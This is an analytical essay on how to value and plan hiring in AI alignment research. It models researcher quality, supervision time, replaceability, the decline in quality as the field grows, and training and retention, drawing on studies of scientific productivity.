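where x and y are the lowest and highest plausible difficulties. A headcount gives 1 / (N ln(y/x)) for everyone. Q is N times the average quality, so the headcount figure is wrong by a factor of q divided by the average quality.

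In the running example, Q and N are both 600. The first 3,000 researcher-years have not solved the problem, so x is now 3,000. With y at a million, ln(y/x) is 5.81. An average hire adds 1/(600 × 5.81), or 0.029 percentage points, and a hire with q = 0.5 adds half as much.

People who reject the logarithmic curve can still weight a hire by q over the average, because one person adds so little to the effort of a field of 600 that any smooth curve is almost straight over that change. For example, *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* guesses that the field has done 10–20% of the work. If that took 3,000 researcher-years, the rest would take another 12,000 to 27,000 at the same rate, or 20 to 45 years for 600 average researchers. Adding one more average researcher would bring the finish 12 to 27 days closer, and adding one with q = 0.5 would bring it closer by half as much.

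A headcount is also correct for a hire picked at random from the field's own distribution. This person will probably be below average, but the small chance that they are worth five or ten average researchers brings their expected value up to exactly the average. The 2022 forum post on the value of a safety career used this argument. It anticipated the objection that a few researchers do most of the important work, and replied that people who don't know where they will fall should treat themselves as a random draw and can reconsider once they have clear signs of being below average.

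A commenter replied that people can often make a reasonable guess about impact in advance, since someone with published research who can get into a top PhD programme has a much higher expected impact than someone without those advantages. This is compatible with the post's argument, because a headcount gives the wrong value only when something known at hiring predicts that the person will be better or worse than average.

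### Typical, average and exceptional hires

The gap between a typical hire and an average one depends on the log-spread σ, which in the running example is 1 for realised output, 0.71 for lasting ability and 0.35 for expected quality at hiring. Relative to an average of 1, a typical hire has quality exp(−σ²/2), and someone at the 99th percentile has quality exp(2.33σ − σ²/2).

To turn these values into reductions in risk, suppose for illustration that each doubling of effort cuts the remaining risk by 5%. Permanently adding one average researcher to a field of 600 increases effort by log₂(601/600), or 0.0024 doublings, which cuts the remaining risk by about 0.012%.

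| Log-spread | Typical hire | 99th-percentile hire | Cut in risk, typical | Cut in risk, 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (realised output) | 0.61 | 6.2 | 0.007% | 0.074% |
| 0.71 (lasting ability) | 0.78 | 4.0 | 0.009% | 0.048% |
| 0.35 (expected quality at hiring) | 0.94 | 2.1 | 0.011% | 0.026% |

The last row applies to new researchers. In that row, a headcount overvalues a typical hire by about 6%, which is trivial compared with the uncertainty in the figure of 5% per doubling. The middle row is closer to the choice between established researchers with long records. The first row describes differences that nobody can see until the work is done.

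The choice of row matters much more for exceptional candidates. A researcher at the 99th percentile of realised output produces ten times as much as the median researcher, but a candidate at the 99th percentile of expected quality is worth only 2.3 typical hires. A funder who paid ten times as much for that candidate as for a typical hire would overpay by a factor of more than four.

If the risk of a disaster is 10%, a relative cut of 0.012% means an average hire has about a 1 in 83,000 chance of preventing it. If the disaster would kill eight billion people, the hire saves 96,000 lives in expectation. Estimates like this can persuade people to change careers, but they are no more reliable than the guess about each doubling.

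They also depend on the hire making a lasting difference to total effort. Suppose the hire works for ten years and the field stays at 600 researchers. Total effort reaches 9,000 researcher-years, of which an average hire contributes ten, so the cut in risk is 0.008% instead of 0.012%. If the field grows by 21% a year, total effort reaches about 21,000 researcher-years and the cut is only 0.003%. The field's growth therefore affects the value of a hire more than the difference between a typical and an average hire does.

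### When qualities don't add up

If only the best contributor counts, a hire adds value only by beating everyone else. The hire's value is the chance of doing so multiplied by the margin over the previous best. A random newcomer to a field of 600 has a 1 in 601 chance of becoming the best. With σ = 1 for realised output and 0.35 for expected quality, the chance is about 1 in 1,100 for a typical hire and about 1 in 90 for a candidate at the 99th percentile of expected quality. The exceptional candidate is therefore about 12 times as likely to become the best, but would be worth only 2.3 times as much as the typical hire if value were the sum of everyone's quality.

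In one online discussion, a participant argued that alignment needs many people thinking in random directions, because some will get lucky. Another replied that this treats alignment as a mathematical problem that one person could solve, as Einstein did with general relativity. In their view, judging a real proposal takes knowledge of cognitive science, law, game theory, machine learning and other fields, which no single researcher or small group could master.

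If the second view is right, teams are complementary and a typical hire may be worth more than their own output. In the earlier team formula with 60 leaders and 540 supporters, one more supporter adds 0.67, about what the average supporter produces in the running example. With the same 60 leaders, one more supporter would add 0.88 if there were 270 supporters and 0.51 if there were 1,080.

Biology offers some evidence on what an extra team member adds. Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015), in *Research groups*, asked 398 British group leaders in the life sciences how many people worked for them, then counted each leader's papers over five years. Groups of the same size differed a great deal, and size explained less than 20% of the variance in the number of papers. The best-fitting straight line was

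papers in five years = 10.1 + 1.9 × (number of group members besides the leader)

The average group had 7.3 people and published 22 papers, or three per person. Each additional member was associated with 1.9 more papers, which is 0.63 of the average per person. This figure already accounts for the leader's time, since the total excludes any papers the leader didn't write because of supervision. A curved line did not fit significantly better than a straight one, so there was no sign that an extra member added less in larger groups. Larger groups published fewer papers per person because the leader's large contribution was spread over more people.

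The 1.9 may be too high, because good leaders probably attract more members and would publish more anyway. It may also be too low, because it omits anything members published without the leader. Quality changed little with group size. Cook and colleagues estimated that groups twice as large received about 9% more citations per paper.

### Do newcomers slow other people down?

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum argued for hiring many more people when, by its count, about 150 worked full-time on technical AI safety. It claimed that such a small field could hardly have made much progress yet, because for every scientist who makes a significant breakthrough, thousands or tens of thousands usually spend decades on the subject. According to the post, alignment probably needed tens of thousands of researchers too, and any one of them might be a year away from the crucial idea.

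A commenter disagreed that progress depends much on the number of people. Companies with a hard technical problem give it to their best people and support them well, and assigning 10,000 people to it would almost never work. The commenter thought many of the researchers most likely to make progress on alignment were busy dealing with newcomers. In interviews, top researchers often complained that their working environment had got worse as people with less context joined, though not all agreed. A field of 10,000 would probably optimise for something measurable that had little to do with progress.

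The post's defender answered that the 10,000 could work in hundreds of organisations of ordinary size. The defender added that few people would claim more start-ups reduce innovation, and that it would be surprising if 150 researchers were the ideal number. The commenter replied that start-ups can measure success in money, while alignment has no such signal. The commenter also argued that most newcomers need mentoring and want to belong to a community, so they can't simply work separately.

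They also disagreed about whether growth had produced new ideas. Another reader saw rapid growth in the number of research groups, but the commenter thought nearly all their agendas were at least five years old. This may be because early researchers had to invent an agenda, whereas later ones can join an existing one. Chu and Evans found a similar pattern in 90 million papers, according to *Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades*. As fields grew, new papers got relatively less attention and established work became harder to challenge.

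In a field of 600, a typical hire adds nothing overall if they reduce everyone else's output by 0.94/600, or 0.16%, which is about four minutes of a 40-hour week for each person. If the hire slowed only the 60 most productive researchers, who do the work of 233 average researchers, each of the 60 would have to lose about ten minutes a week. One newcomer could hardly take up four minutes of every researcher's week in meetings, but a general decline in the quality of discussion could reduce output by that much.

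If a field grew over a longer period from 150 to 600 people of similar quality and its total output stayed the same, the average researcher would be producing a quarter as much as before. The complaints from top researchers don't suggest a loss that large. The commenter's case is stronger if progress depends on a dozen people who could solve the central problem, because losing a tenth of their time might then outweigh the work of hundreds of typical hires.

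Newcomers could also do harmful work. The same commenter thought many of them misunderstand the problem and end up making AI more capable under the name of alignment. Other critics worry that alignment research will give decision-makers false confidence, or that researchers will publish dangerous ideas because publishing helps their careers. A commenter on *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers* disagreed, arguing that research can hardly do net harm unless it spreads dangerous information or wastes a mentor's time.

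Suppose a fifth of typical hires do harmful work. The rest contribute 0.8 × 0.94, or about 0.75 average researcher-years per hire each year, so each harmful researcher would have to undo 3.8 a year to cancel this out. That seems unlikely for ordinary capabilities research, which already has so many more people and so much more computing power than alignment research that one more person makes little difference. A rare idea that makes every AI model more capable could easily do that much damage, but a typical hire is less likely to have such an idea than an exceptional hire.

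### Supervision

A new hire takes other researchers' time most directly through supervision, and MATS, the mentorship programme, has measured some of that time. Scholars told Rocket and colleagues that their mentors spent an average of 3.0 hours a week communicating with them, with a median of 2.0. For 95% of the mentors, time for another scholar would have come out of their own projects.

Three hours is 7.5% of a 40-hour week. If the supervisor is an average researcher, a typical hire's net contribution falls from 0.94 to about 0.87. If the supervisor is in the top 5%, whose average quality is 5.2, it falls to 0.55. It reaches zero only if the supervisor's quality is 12.5, about that of the best researcher in the field of 600. But the three hours cover only communication, and supervisors also spend time reading drafts and thinking about someone else's project. If supervision takes six hours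 in total, the net contribution reaches zero at a supervisor quality of 6.3, which about six people in the field exceed.

Most of this demand on supervisors' time is temporary. Three hours a week for ten weeks is 30 hours, or 1.5% of a supervisor's working year. Even if the supervisor is in the top 5%, a typical hire who can then work independently makes up for the lost work in about a month. Many mentors also said that scholars had advanced the mentors' own projects.

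Some of the work doesn't need a senior researcher. MATS employs research managers who hold weekly check-ins with scholars and report problems to the mentors. The median scholar and the median mentor both reported getting 10% more done as a result. These are people's own estimates, but a manager who really made ten average researchers 10% more productive would add as much as one average researcher.

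The limit on supervisors' time may matter more than the hours themselves. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that many organisations with money to hire could not take on more juniors. A senior researcher can mentor only a few people before the mentoring gets worse, so organisations look for people who can set their own direction and need little supervision. At an organisation that has reached this limit, a typical newcomer either adds nothing or takes a place from someone else.

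AI may be widening the gap between a typical newcomer and an average researcher. Interviewees said that experienced engineers notice when an AI system has written badly designed code, while juniors often accept code that someone later has to rewrite. Organisations expected that they would need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years. If they are right, the gap will grow.

Employers also want better ways to tell who can work independently. Some told MATS that a three-month fellowship is often too short, while others preferred four-week trials that would let them screen four to five times as many people. If better information raised the correlation between forecasts and ability from 0.5 to 0.7, the value of a typical candidate would fall from 0.94 to 0.88, and the value of one at the 99th percentile would rise from 2.1 to 2.8.

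### Who would have done the job otherwise

Even a productive hire adds little if someone equally good would have taken the job. Let r be the chance that another candidate would have filled it, q′ that candidate's expected quality, and s the chance that the candidate will do alignment research even without the job. The net gain to the field is

net gain = q − r(1 − s)q′

MATS asked scholars what they would have done that winter without the programme. Of those scholars, 37% said they would have done independent alignment research, about a third of them with a mentor. Others would have worked at technology companies or taken classes. If rejected candidates are similar, s is 0.37, though research without a mentor is probably worth less. Suppose also that another typical candidate would have filled the job with 80% probability. A typical hire's net gain is then 0.94 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.63), or 0.47.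 The net gain from a candidate at the 99th percentile, with the same typical runner-up, is 1.7. That is 3.6 times the gain from a typical hire, compared with 2.3 times if nobody else would have filled the job.

The 2022 post on careers argued that replaceability was a smaller problem in alignment than elsewhere because the field had room to grow. That is less convincing for junior jobs now. A 2026 forum review of hiring projected that 2,000–2,500 people would finish AI safety fellowships that year, several times the number of technical researchers on McAleese's list. When MATS was short of money in the winter of 2023–24, it considered the applicants it narrowly rejected generally quite talented. But the 2026 review also found that many fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for, so a strong candidate doesn't always displace somebody.

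A large influx of excellent researchers can also displace established ones. Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, studied what happened when more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated after 1992, many of them to the United States. Soviet and American mathematicians had worked separately for decades and had different specialities. In the late 1980s there were 1.4 Soviet papers for every American one in integral equations, but only 0.06 in statistics. American mathematicians therefore faced many new competitors in some fields and hardly any in others.

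Americans whose work overlapped most with Soviet mathematics became less productive and less likely to write an outstanding paper. More of them moved to weaker institutions or stopped publishing. The émigrés' papers roughly made up for the loss, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the émigrés greatly increased total output. The émigrés' students did better than other students at the same institutions, but this gain was smaller than the loss to students of American advisers in the affected fields.

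Limited university posts and journal space may explain much of this. If journals publish a fixed number of papers, the paper count can't rise much even when the mathematics improves. Alignment research has grown quickly and publishes much of its work online, so newcomers should displace fewer people than in mathematics. The two fields are more alike when alignment funding or supervision is fixed.

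Senior people are harder to replace, and they can create jobs for others. Suppose an average researcher joins and supervises three typical juniors who could not otherwise have been hired. Supervising each junior for three hours a week takes 22.5% of the researcher's time, leaving 0.78 of the researcher's own output. The juniors together produce 2.8, but 37% of that would have happened anyway, so they add 1.8. The total is about 2.6, more than the 2.1 expected from a newcomer at the 99th percentile.

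## How average quality changes as the field grows, and what growth target follows

One hire hardly affects the average quality of a field of 600 researchers, but several hundred could. If the best people tend to join first, each new group will be weaker than the one before, and quality-weighted effort (Q) will grow more slowly than headcount (N). A funder who wants twice as much alignment research would then need more than twice as many researchers.

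### Do good scientists increase as fast as scientists?

In *Little Science, Big Science*, the 1963 book that contains his square-root law, Derek de Solla Price argued that the number of good scientists grows more slowly than the total number of scientists. In *The Chicago lectures; Derek J. de Solla Price, part 2*, he also warned that the countries with the most science were already having trouble finding highly talented people, and that employing them was rapidly becoming more expensive.

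Nicholas Rescher proposed in 1978 that first-rate results grow with the logarithm of a field's total output, and that lower grades of work grow with fractional powers of it, such as the square root. Each doubling of total output therefore adds a fixed number of first-rate results but multiplies the number of square-root-grade results by 1.4. In *Epistemetrics* (2006), Rescher calls this "quality retardation" and applies it to people as well as results, writing that elites are "not just increasingly exclusive but slower growing as well".

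Cotton-Barratt traces the logarithm to Rescher, who observed that first-rate discoveries arrived at a steady pace while the resources spent on science grew exponentially. Logarithmic returns would produce that pattern, and Rescher suggested that the limits of scientific instruments might be responsible. The number of new drugs approved each year in the United States has also stayed roughly constant despite exponentially growing budgets.

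The origin of the square-root rule is less well documented. Rescher called it Rousseau's law, after Jean-Jacques Rousseau, and described it as well known in the study of elites. Furner (2002), in *Rousseau's law*, asked a mailing list of bibliometricians who had first credited Rousseau with it and on what evidence. The linguist George Zipf had complained in 1949 that nobody could point to the passage in Rousseau.

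Wagner-Döbler (2001), in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, tested these ideas on nineteenth-century mathematics and physics by comparing the number of first-rate contributors with the total number of people working in each field. The logarithm fitted reasonably well except early in each discipline, where a square root fitted better. Higher grades did grow more slowly than lower ones, but the relationship fluctuated a lot, which Wagner-Döbler took as a sign that science advances in cycles. Mathematics followed the same pattern as physics, so the limits of instruments can't be the whole explanation.

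The square-root result is the relevant one for a young field like alignment. McAleese estimates that headcount grows by 21% a year. If total output grew at that rate and good work grew with the square root of total output, total output would double in 3.6 years and good work in 7.3.

I would not rely on that figure, though, and neither should a funder.

Any count of first-rate contributors depends on who later became famous, and only so many people can be famous. If historians remember about the same number of scientists from each decade, the count will rise steadily while science grows exponentially, so it will look logarithmic in the size of the field even if average quality never changes. Cotton-Barratt also doubted that the number of such contributors was a good measure of progress.

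### A constant share of cited physicists

Cole and Meyer (1985) tested Price's claim in *Little science, big science revisited* and found that the share of physicists who were cited stayed roughly constant across hiring cohorts from 1963 to 1975, so the number of contributors grew in proportion to the number of entrants. They counted a physicist as cited if he or she received at least one citation within three years of appointment.

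The design is good because it covers both an expansion and a contraction, but one citation is a very low bar. Suppose 55% of a cohort pass it, quality is lognormal with a log-spread (σ) of 1, and everybody's quality falls by 10%. The share who pass drops only to 51%, which could easily look constant, while the share who meet the old standard for the top 1% drops by a quarter. Citations may also have become easier to get during the boom, when more physicists were writing papers that could cite a newcomer.

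The result is therefore decent evidence that physics didn't fill up with people who contributed nothing. It provides little evidence for or against Price's claim, which was about high-quality scientists.

### Self-selection into research

Ekerdt and Wu (2024) estimate the change in researchers' average ability more directly in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*. They start from the fact that the share of the American labour force working in research has tripled since the 1960s. If able people are more likely to choose research, this expansion must have drawn in less able people.

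In Ekerdt and Wu's model, people differ in how much they gain from college, how good they would be at research, and how good they would be at other graduate jobs. They choose whether to go to college and then whether to become researchers. Ekerdt and Wu fitted the model to employment and earnings data and estimated that the average ability of American researchers fell by about 49% between 1960 and 2017.

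Part of the evidence is that people who left research for other graduate work earned less than the researchers who stayed. If people close to the margin are the most likely to move, the marginal researcher is less able than the average one. Ekerdt and Wu also cite Danish research by Akcigit, Pearce and Prato, which found that the average IQ of PhD students fell substantially as the number of PhD places grew after 2002.

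In an appendix updated in July 2026, Ekerdt and Wu also counted citations to patents from the first ten years of each inventor's career, adjusted for the year, the technology and the number of co-inventors. Inventors who got their first patent in the 2010s received about 42% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s. Scores on a military aptitude test also fell and became more spread out between two cohorts of scientists and engineers, but not among other workers.

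Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge that the patent results have other explanations. Later inventors may have had less experience or needed to learn more before they could contribute. The main estimate also relies on earnings, which are a doubtful measure of research ability for the same reasons that pay is a poor way to weight alignment researchers.

The estimate also transfers badly to alignment because most of the 49% comes from the growth of college education, while alignment recruits mainly from people who already have degrees. Among college graduates, the share who became researchers fell, which slightly raised average ability. The finding about people who changed jobs is more relevant because it compares graduates with other graduates, but it gives only the direction of the effect.

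If the share of people in research triples and their average ability halves, quality-weighted research per worker rises only about 1.5 times. Halving would be a strong effect, but it couldn't explain most of the decline in research productivity. Slate Star Codex's *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018) describes estimates that each researcher now contributes about 25 times less to economic growth than ninety years earlier. One explanation from a conference on the subject was that only the best researchers make progress and they are already in the field, but halving average ability would account for only a factor of two.

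Returns can also diminish among equally able researchers. In the mathematical model of *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (2026), a researcher can either extend the frontier of knowledge or learn what others have found. A larger community moves the frontier faster, so each member must spend more of their time catching up. A slowdown after a period of growth is therefore weak evidence that the newcomers were less able.

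### How many people it takes to double effort

These studies leave open how quickly quality would fall in alignment, but we can work out what different assumptions imply. Suppose the 600 researchers are the best 5% of a pool of 12,000 people who could do the work, and the field expands to include the best 10%. For a lognormal pool, the earlier formula for the share of the top fraction gives

growth in Q = Φ(σ − k after) / Φ(σ − k before)

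where k is 1.64 for the top 5% and 1.28 for the top 10%. With σ = 1, the top 5% account for 26% of what the whole pool could produce and the top 10% for 39%, so Q rises 1.5 times, from 600 to 900. With σ = 0.35, the log-spread of expected quality at hiring, the shares are 9.8% and 17.6%, and Q rises 1.8 times, to 1,080. The newcomers are half as productive as the existing researchers in the first case and 80% as productive in the second.

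Doubling Q takes 3.4 times the headcount (about 2,050 people) if σ = 1, and 2.3 times (about 1,360) if σ = 0.35. The table shows the headcount needed for several targets and how long it would take to reach at 21% growth a year.

| Target for yearly effort | Quality stays the same | σ = 0.35 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times Q | 1.5 times N, 2.1 years | 1.6 times N, 2.5 years | 2.0 times N, 3.6 years |
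| 2 times Q | 2 times N, 3.6 years | 2.3 times N, 4.3 years | 3.4 times N, 6.4 years |
| 3 times Q | 3 times N, 5.8 years | 3.7 times N, 6.9 years | 8.2 times N, 11.0 years |

The column for σ = 1 assumes that people join in exact order of what they will later produce. Nobody can sort candidates that well, and the resulting field would vary too little in output. The top 5% of a pool with σ = 1 have a log-spread of only 0.37, whereas studies of real researchers find values around 0.7 to 1.2. If employers instead select on expected quality, which has a log-spread of 0.35, from a pool whose realised output has σ = 1, the output of the people they hire has a log-spread of about 0.95, which is within the observed range. The middle column is therefore the better guess, and the last one is a pessimistic limit.

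In the middle column, a 21% rise in headcount raises Q by about 18% in the first year. Raising Q by 21% would require 25% more people.

The pool may also grow, as more students learn machine learning and more people hear about alignment. Average quality falls only if the field takes in a larger share of the pool. If the pool grew by 10% a year while headcount grew by 21%, Q would double in 3.9 years with σ = 0.35 and 4.6 years with σ = 1. Ekerdt and Wu make the same point about the whole economy, calling the losses from self-selection transitional because they stop once research no longer takes a growing share of workers.

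### If the best candidates have not joined yet

The calculation assumes that alignment already has the strongest people in its pool, which is doubtful. Early researchers joined because they were worried about AI, often when the work was obscure and badly paid. Many people who would be better at it may be working on AI capabilities, in finance or in pure mathematics. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has talked about asking the world's best scientists, including the mathematician Terence Tao, to work on AI safety once AI systems get closer to a dangerous level. This plan assumes that such people are not in the field now.

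Suppose instead that the 600 researchers come from just below the top 5% of the pool, between the 90th and 95th percentiles, and that the field grows by adding the 600 people above them. Headcount doubles, but Q triples with σ = 1 and rises 2.25 times with σ = 0.35. If the best joined first, 200 recruits would be enough to double Q with σ = 1, and about 460 with σ = 0.35.

The truth is probably between the two extremes. If joining depends mostly on interest in the subject and little on ability, newcomers will be about as good as existing researchers, and Q will grow in proportion to headcount. The effect can also change over time. Growth might raise average quality while alignment is becoming a respectable career, then lower it once most of the strong candidates have heard of the subject and decided whether to join.

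An organisation can check which case it is in by giving successive groups of applicants the same test, scored by raters who don't know which year an application comes from. A rising acceptance standard isn't enough to tell, since a programme can become more selective just because more weak candidates apply.

### Yearly effort and accumulated effort

Doubling yearly effort (Q) is different from doubling accumulated effort (z). The effort model depends on z, which is about 3,000 researcher-years in the running example.

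With 600 average researchers and no growth, z would double in five years while Q stayed the same. With 21% growth in headcount, z doubles in 3.5 to 4.0 years, depending on how fast quality falls. This range is much narrower than the 3.6 to 6.4 years for Q because people who are already in the field or join soon do most of the work needed to double z.

| | Quality stays the same | σ = 0.35 | σ = 1 |
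|---|---|---|---|
| Time to double Q at 21% growth | 3.6 years | 4.3 years | 6.4 years |
| Time to double z at 21% growth | 3.5 years | 3.7 years | 4.0 years |
| Yearly growth in N needed to double z in three years | 37% | 45% | 75% |

Accumulated effort (z) is a better basis for a target than Q because the next doubling of z has a definite value in the model, the 12% chance of success calculated earlier. The value of doubling Q depends on how long the field sustains the higher level.

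The last row of the table shows that the required growth rate depends heavily on the deadline. Someone who expects to have four years can reach the target at about the present growth rate, even if quality falls. If they expect only three, they need much faster growth, so the decline in quality does more harm and there is less time to train anyone.

AI assistance could make up the difference. If AI multiplies everyone's output by 1.5, a field that stopped growing at 600 people would still double z in 3.3 years. But a planner who relies on this has to be confident that AI speeds up the alignment work that matters, not mainly easily measured tasks.

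All these figures assume that the 3,000 past researcher-years had the same average quality as the present field. If average quality has already been falling, the past work is worth more than 3,000 researcher-years at today's quality, and doubling it would take longer.

### Counting diminishing returns once

Rescher's law and Cotton-Barratt's model both contain a logarithm, so a planner who uses the first to convert researchers into first-rate work and then enters the result into the second would discount the same growth twice. This is an easy mistake to make. The natural logarithm of 3,000 is 8.01 and that of 6,000 is 8.70, so doubling effort would look like an increase of only 9%. With the same range of difficulties as before, the calculated chance of success would be 1.4% instead of 12%.

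The logarithm in Cotton-Barratt's model comes from uncertainty about how hard the problem is, so it would apply even if every researcher were identical. A fall in average quality is a separate effect, so quality-weighted effort is a legitimate input to the model. Rescher's logarithm is an alternative description of the returns to a whole field, so it should replace the model's curve if anyone uses it at all.

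A less obvious version of the mistake is to count the newcomers' lower productivity twice. Suppose the history of similar fields suggests that each doubling of headcount cuts the remaining risk by 5%. If the newcomers in those fields were weaker, the 5% already reflects that. With σ = 1, doubling headcount from the top 5% to the top 10% of a pool raises Q by only 0.58 of a doubling, so a full doubling of Q must have cut the risk by about 8%. A planner who keeps the 5% and also reduces the newcomers' weights will value a doubling of headcount at 3%.

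Ekerdt and Wu correct the same error in economics. Earlier estimates attributed the whole decline in research productivity to ideas becoming harder to find. Separating out the fall in researchers' average ability made the models' predicted long-run growth rate 1.85 times as high. The size of this correction depends on a strong assumption in the 2024 version of the model, that new ideas are proportional to quality-weighted research labour. Erdil and colleagues warn that the aggregate American data give no particular support to the idea that more researchers have driven productivity growth.

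### Training and selection

Broad training increases the number of candidates, but Q rises only when they find work. A technical field of 730 people that grows by 21% a year creates 153 new jobs, plus another 73 openings if 10% of its staff leave. The 2026 forum review projected that 2,000–2,500 people would finish fellowships that year, which is roughly ten for every opening. This ratio somewhat overstates the competition, because some fellows do governance work, return to their degrees or take several fellowships. Even so, a shortage of trainees is very unlikely to limit the field's growth at that rate.

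More trainees can still raise quality by giving employers a wider choice. Suppose candidates' expected quality has a log-spread of 0.35 and a hire picked at random is worth 1 on average. If the employer can take the top tenth, the average is 1.76. With twenty candidates per job instead of ten, the average rises to 1.95, so doubling the amount of training makes each hire only 11% better. The extra training would be more useful if it reached people who differ from current candidates, such as experienced researchers from other subjects.

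Selective programmes spend their supervisors' time on fewer people. MATS accepted about 64 of its 429 applicants for winter 2023–24. If the applicants' expected quality had a log-spread of 0.35 and MATS picked the best, the accepted scholars were on average 1.64 times as good as the average applicant. The next 64 would have been 1.23 times as good as the average applicant, or three-quarters as good as the first group, so doubling the intake would have raised quality-weighted output by 75%.

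That is a fairly small loss, which suggests that a programme with good applicants should expand if it can find mentors. But MATS's view of its best applicants seems to imply a log-spread of 1.04, and at that spread the second group would be only about 40% as good as the first. The case for expansion therefore depends on how well the programme can predict who will succeed, which MATS could test by following up the applicants it narrowly rejected.

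The net gain is smaller for both kinds of training because some people, perhaps 37% in the case of MATS, would have done alignment research anyway. A programme shouldn't count all of their later work as its own, though it may have improved that work.

### Paying exceptional mathematicians

A recurring proposal is to spend much more on a few outstanding people. In one online discussion, participants suggested that MIRI offer Terence Tao $10 million for six months' work, or $500,000 a year to spend half his time on alignment and the rest on whatever he liked.

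Suppose an average alignment researcher costs $150,000 a year. Then $10 million pays for 67 researcher-years and $500,000 pays for 3.3. When expected quality is estimated from long publication records, its log-spread is about 0.64, so a person whose record ranks them one in a million would be worth about 17 average researchers. Six months of that person's time would equal 8.5 researcher-years, so it would be a bargain at $500,000 but far too expensive at $10 million.

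But a record in mathematics may be a much weaker guide to alignment research. If it predicts only half as well, the log-spread falls to 0.32 and the person does as much as about 4.3 average researchers. Six months of their work then equals 2.2 researcher-years, and even $500,000 would buy more work elsewhere. The main uncertainty is how well mathematical skill transfers, which a short paid trial could help settle.

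The proposal looks better than this for two reasons. Many organisations already have money they can't spend on juniors because they lack supervisors, so hiring an independent researcher may not mean giving up 3.3 ordinary researcher-years. A famous recruit could also attract others, as the émigré chemists did in the United States.

Several participants said that recruiting such people is difficult. One said that funders had offered a few leading academics salaries above $500,000, and that people in machine learning and computer science often refused because they were used to such offers. Some might see a large offer as a kind of bribe. A former MIRI recruiter thought the main obstacle was weak management, since an organisation needs somebody to direct the people it hires. Other participants doubted that anyone could tell whether a highly paid newcomer was making progress.

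Exceptional people also tend to have good alternatives. Bell, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *Do Tax Cuts Produce More Einsteins?*, linked patent and tax records for 1.2 million American inventors and found that the private returns to innovation are extremely skewed. A modest rise in everyone's pay would therefore do little to attract exceptional people, and would mostly go to people who would have taken the job anyway.

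The discussion also suggested a cheaper improvement, which is to make hiring faster and more predictable. Some participants said that MIRI's application process asked for months of unpaid work, such as publishing on a specialist forum, with no promise of a job. One software engineer had published technical work on a problem MIRI said it cared about, waited months for a reply and got one dismissive sentence. He or she found an ordinary programming job in less than a month. A slow, uncertain process probably lowers the average quality of the applicants who stay in it, because good candidates have the most to lose from it.

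### Keeping researchers

If 10% of researchers leave alignment each year and the field still grows by 21%, halving the departures would raise growth to 26% without extra hiring. Headcount would double in 3.0 years instead of 3.6. The people who stay need no training, and employers know much more about them than about new candidates.

The table compares how many people it takes to add 60 to Q, a tenth of the field's yearly effort.

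| Group | Average quality | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Next-best candidates in the pool, σ = 0.35 | 0.85 | 71 |
| Random current researchers who would have left | 1 | 60 |
| Candidates at the 99th percentile of expected quality | 2.1 | 29 |
| Current researchers in the top tenth by long records | 2.6 | 23 |

The last two groups are small. Finding 29 candidates at the 99th percentile means assessing about 2,900 people. If departures are random, only six of the field's top 60 leave each year, so keeping all six would add 16. Paying a lot to keep them would still be worthwhile, because replacing them would take about 18 of the next-best candidates and their supervisors' time.

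Retaining a researcher adds to the field only if they would otherwise have stopped doing alignment research. Someone who moves from a non-profit to an AI company's alignment team has not left the field, so a pay rise that prevents the move may add nothing. Even if nobody left, the field would keep only 60 more people a year, about half of the 126 it gains from 21% growth.
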